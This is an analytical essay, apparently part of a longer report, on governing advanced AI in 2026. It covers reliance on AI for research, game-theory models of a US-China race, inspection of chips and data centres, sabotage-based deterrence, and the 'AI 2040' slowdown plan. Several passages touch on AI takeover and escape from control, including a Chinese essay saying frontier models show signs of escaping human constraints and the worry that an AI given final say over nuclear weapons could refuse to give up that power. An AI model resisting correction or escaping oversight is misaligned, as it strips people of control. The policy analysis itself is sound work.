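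A company could separate the two explanations by having independent experts recheck a random sample of the work that staff had accepted. Finding few serious mistakes would mean the staff were right to intervene less, while finding many would be a sign that they had stopped exercising judgement. It would also help to know whether a researcher's objection can stop an experiment, say for a week, or only sends the same proposal to another manager, because only the first gives the researcher real power.

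The delegation of AI research to AI systems in 2026 was probably still reversible. In February, people led more than 99% of Anthropic's AI research work by the company's own measure. Many of them presumably still work there and could take back the 26% that Claude led by August, although research would slow down. Taking work back will become harder as staff leave or lose practice. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. At OpenAI, attendance at several teams' sessions for helping researchers with their experiments fell during 2026 as people turned to AI agents, and one team stopped holding them. Such sessions are one way experts pass on what they know, though they are not essential in themselves.

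Companies could test whether they can reduce their reliance on AI before they need to. A team could work for a week without its agents, or with an older and better understood model, and record what it could no longer do. Slower work would be expected after giving up a useful tool. It would be much more serious if the team could not retrain a model, find a fault or safely shut down an experiment without the AI's help.

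## Whether limits could be enforced, and how the proposals compare

In late 2026, people at the leading AI companies could still stop their research if a government ordered them to. Whether a government would give that order depends largely on what it expects its rivals to do. The United States and China matter most, because their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI and each country fears what the other would do with a lead.

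### A game between two rivals

A simple game shows when two such rivals would hold back. Two equally capable countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence. Building a safe one first is worth 100 points, and coming second is worth nothing. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If either races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both equally. The 15% comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), and the other numbers are invented. The table shows one country's average score.

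| This country | Its rival | Score if a catastrophe costs 100 | Score if a catastrophe costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Holds back | 70 | 25 |
| Holds back | Races | −15 | −60 |
| Races | Races | 27.5 | −17.5 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and score 27.5 each, though each would have scored 50 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 400, the game is a trust dilemma, in which racing is better only when the rival races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the loss exceeds about 233.

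*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. States have a strategic reason to race only if they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, but a technology that powerful would also carry the greatest risk of war and of loss of control. Leaders act on the danger they perceive, however, so a president who thought the risk of catastrophe was 1% would race even if the true risk were 15%.

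Countries are also rarely equal. In Roussel and colleagues' fuller model, rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it. Restraint becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. The group thinks the conditions for a stable moratorium are limited today but improving, because experts and the public are more worried than they were. Two of its members, including Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Public polls are also weak evidence of what heads of government believe.

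Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a catastrophe means losing 400 points, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is less than a 37% chance that its rival is secretly racing. If a catastrophe means losing 100 points, each country has a reason to cheat, since racing secretly brings 70 points instead of 50. But if the rival finds out early enough to join the race, the cheat gets only 27.5 points, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of that exceeds 47%. Imperfect inspections could therefore sustain an agreement even between countries that would otherwise race.

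### How long a pause could last

Detecting violations in time may become harder the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country whose rival is six months behind and at first gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped alone, the rival would have less and less to learn from it and would need 12 months to catch up. In this model, a country could therefore pause briefly without an agreement and keep its lead.

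A law that only slowed the leader could do more harm. In Gan's model, some such laws reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because the rival can catch up when AI is already very capable. This is a problem for pacing laws that one country adopts alone.

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that secretly restarted its research would advance faster than it could have when the pause began. In the example, the time the rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. The agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, when a country would have less than seven months to respond to cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement worth keeping for about 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible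 from the start.

The exact months mean little, because Gan had to assume values for almost everything, including what each country stands to gain. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason why a pause should limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

### How inspectors could check

Most proposals for inspection start with chips. Because few firms make advanced chips, governments could record each new one and track it to its data centre. Sellers' records would help inspectors find the chips already in use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

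An inspector who knows where a chip is still has to learn what it is doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the developer train and run its declared models in the way it claims?
- Do those models pass the tests that the rules require?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Does the country have large data centres that it has not declared?

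They propose six largely independent ways to look for answers.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip logs traces of its own activity | The chip's supplier may have left a secret way round them |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
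| Sensors | Meters measure a data centre's power use, and inspectors repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the total adds up | A cheat could design code or data to fool the inspectors |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may not report anything |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie successfully |
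| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries may not believe the findings |

Whistleblower schemes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, so states could begin with them. If each of the three had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66%, above the 47% needed in the game. But they might not fail independently, since all three work less well against a small and loyal team.

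Automated research would make such a team more practical. If everyone who knew about a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it each year, a project with 500 people would almost certainly be exposed within a year. With 20 people and thousands of AI researchers, the chance would be about 18%. In a closed state, the chance of exposure could be far lower, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

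The technical methods depend less on loyalty, but rivals will not willingly show each other their models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check compliance without requiring them to. As a data centre works, its hardware produces a short code for each piece of data it uses, including the model and the training program. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if someone later substituted different data. The two countries also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected country sends its real data there, and the codes confirm that it is genuine. The other country's secret tests then run on the data, and only the results come out.

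The codes are only as reliable as the cryptography behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms they found weaknesses in, so the designers of such a system would have to find out whether the algorithms they use are affected.

#### What remains hard

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Verification equipment outside the chips might take only months to develop and install, while new features inside the chips would take years, partly because nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very difficult to verify even after five years, since armies have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their weapons.

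Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic and expects data-centre monitoring equipment to take one or two years. The companies appear to expect AI to take over most of their research in 2027 or 2028. If the longer estimate is right, states would therefore have to rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers during the years when a lead could grow fastest.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they considered, but they warn that a determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers solve several open problems. For example, inspectors need a way to tell from network data that a group of chips ran only the work its owner declared, and a way to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design. Governments could fund work on both problems now.

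Even perfect inspection could confirm only that a country kept its training runs below the limit of 10²⁴ operations, not that models trained within that limit were safe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree on inspections might restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, which he founded, and Dan Hendrycks call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other would destroy it in return.

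Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate others through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The three think the leading states are already in this position, since an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. They want governments to make the threat more stable by preparing for it and stating in advance how they would escalate.

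The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it thinks a project is about to achieve. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that detecting a dangerous project is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Recent experience supports this, as outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used to train its 2026 models, even though it is a private company that publishes a good deal about its work. A foreign intelligence agency could make a similar mistake about a military project and bomb a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one.

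*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could escalate into war and could become less effective as states protected their projects. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, missile strikes would be the only option left, so every crisis over AI would begin close to war.

Without an agreement, states might choose sabotage even when cooperation would serve them better. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions, starting with a game they play only once. In that game, mutual cooperation gives the fastest economic growth, but both players choose sabotage. This supports the MAIM proposal's prediction that states will choose sabotage, but not the hope that the outcome will be stable. The finding may not hold when the same governments deal with each other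 repeatedly, because a single round leaves out the chance to build trust or punish cheating later.

### A negotiated slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed alternative to both racing and sabotage. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. They put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%.

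In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, and companies publish how they train their models. Companies continue to develop AI under a limit on its abilities, which both governments raise at the same rate. Around 2035 they pause at the level of the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AI systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by AI from other companies and countries.

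The plan also includes safeguards in case the deal collapses. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's newer data centres, or both could build new ones in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. This directly addresses the problem in Gan's model, because neither side could easily use the computing power it had gained during the pause. Neither measure would affect chips that a country had hidden.

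Those chips are one reason the authors do not want to wait longer. They assume that a dishonest government could hide about 1.5% of its country's chips, and calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous intelligence explosion. That estimate depends heavily on slowing research into algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, then after just under four years the hidden 1.5% could do what all of the country's chips can do today.

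Whether to keep efficient algorithms secret is a difficult choice, and it came up in the online debate about the AI Futures Project's announcement. One reader wanted to restrict new discoveries to vetted researchers and place Chinese and American staff in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any dangerous algorithm and could run it in secret. Publishing the algorithm would make it available to everyone else too. The plan therefore tries to slow such discoveries while keeping research public, and its authors regard a stricter version, called Plan S, as a serious option.

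#### Would either side accept it?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that bargaining is the harder problem. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American research and time to catch up, but those concessions are what Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections that verify compliance cannot make a deal attractive to both sides. MIRI's prohibition has the same difficulty, since Scher and colleagues admit it would give up the American lead.

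The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains how the two governments would see each other's computing but not how they would reach decisions. For example, American assessors might think it was safe to raise the limit while Chinese assessors disagreed. If either side could veto an increase, the limit might stay where it was until one side left the deal. Without a veto, one country might have to accept a risk it had rejected.

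Plan A would also end with humans deliberately giving up some control. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the plan, governments would give AI the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers in about 2040, once researchers were very confident that the AI was aligned. Human leaders would still make ordinary policy. This is meant to prevent coups and wars, but an AI able to refuse a president's order to launch missiles could presumably also refuse an order to give up its powers. Choosing to delegate after years of study is better than drifting into it, but later generations might be unable to reverse the choice.

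### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States was willing to talk to China about AI but not to limit it jointly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for discussing incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

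As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to what he called the hoax of global warming and rejected cooperation with China because the United States was ahead, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes both remarks. The second is almost exactly the objection Friedman expects Washington to make to Plan A. Days later, Trump again refused to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

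Warnings about AI in official Chinese writing grew stronger. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In terms of the game, the essay suggests that some people close to the leadership think a catastrophe would be very harmful. It does not commit China to holding back, and a rival might suspect that it was meant to encourage others to slow down.

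Other governments and the United Nations tried to start broader agreements that month:

- On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.
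- On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported.
- On 30 November, the British prime minister's office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

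Incident alerts and outside testing could give governments the information they need to pace AI research. None of these initiatives would yet limit what a company may build. The Manchester Compact has a practical advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China both belong to the G20, but the compact will need their consent.

### Five approaches compared

The table compares the main proposals. In it, "prohibition" means MIRI's version, and "steering" means using AI and public policy to change which technologies arrive first.

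| Approach | What it restricts | Who decides | Routes it addresses | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Large training runs and research on more capable general AI | An international council, led at first by the United States and China | Takeover, outpacing and capture by an AI company | States agree early and can find hidden chips and research | A secret project succeeds, or governments abuse their powers |
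| Pacing | The speed at which companies improve AI and use it for research | National regulators, and companies until there are laws | Outpacing, and partly takeover and delegation | A year or two of extra research makes a large difference | A foreign rival catches up, or reviewers miss what matters |
| Steering | Dangerous technologies, while protective ones get more support | Governments, funders and institutions with AI advisers | Outpacing and delegation, and capture if many people have good AI | Trustworthy AI arrives before the worst threats | Protection comes too late, or people stop questioning the advice |
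| Deterrence | Projects that could let one state dominate | Rival governments and their armed forces | Capture by a state, and takeover if it delays dangerous systems | States can recognize a dangerous project and sabotage it without war | A false alarm starts a war, or a project goes unnoticed |
| Negotiated slowdown | AI abilities, under a limit that rises over time | The United States and China together | Takeover, outpacing and capture | Both prefer a tie to a race, and inspectors can find nearly all chips | The deal collapses, or the two cannot agree on the limit |

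Prohibition and a negotiated slowdown would address the most routes, but they require the cooperation that Trump has rejected. Deterrence requires no agreement, but it leaves the decision to the people most likely to mistake a rival's research for an attack. Pacing is the only approach that a single government could adopt immediately with an ordinary law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now favours starting with pacing and then inviting China to match the American rules. He expects American restraint to slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. Gan's model gives the same result, but it takes its figures for how quickly China would catch up from the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent evidence.

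Delegation gets the least attention. A country could obey every limit in the table and still let legal AI models make more and more of its decisions. Negotiated limits could even encourage this if each government relied on its own AI to interpret the other's inspection data. To prevent this, someone would have to require that people remain able to do part of that work themselves, and none of the international proposals makes this a central condition.

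### Control over AI or over technology

Most of these proposals try to control AI systems, on the assumption that people who control AI can also control what it invents. The wider field has the same emphasis. In a 2023 review of the literature on advanced AI governance, Matthijs Maas defined the field broadly enough to include helping the world choose what role advanced AI should play in its future. But the work he collected is mainly about AI's risks, the companies and governments that shape AI, and policies for its development and use. The review discusses other technologies largely for their lessons, such as how states came to limit nuclear weapons.

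If people lost control of AI, they would probably lose control of its inventions too. But keeping AI obedient would not prevent it from developing dangerous technologies for someone who wants them. Even if a treaty ensured that every AI system did as its owner asked, a government could still ask for a factory that copies itself. Another agreement would have to cover the factory, and its inspectors would need access to industrial sites as well as data centres.

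Plan A would give governments some control over what AI produces. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, countries would confine AI-assisted industrial growth to special economic zones, so that all parties could watch for new weapons and for one country growing fast enough to overpower the others. Inspectors would still have to tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one, and counting chips would not help them do it.
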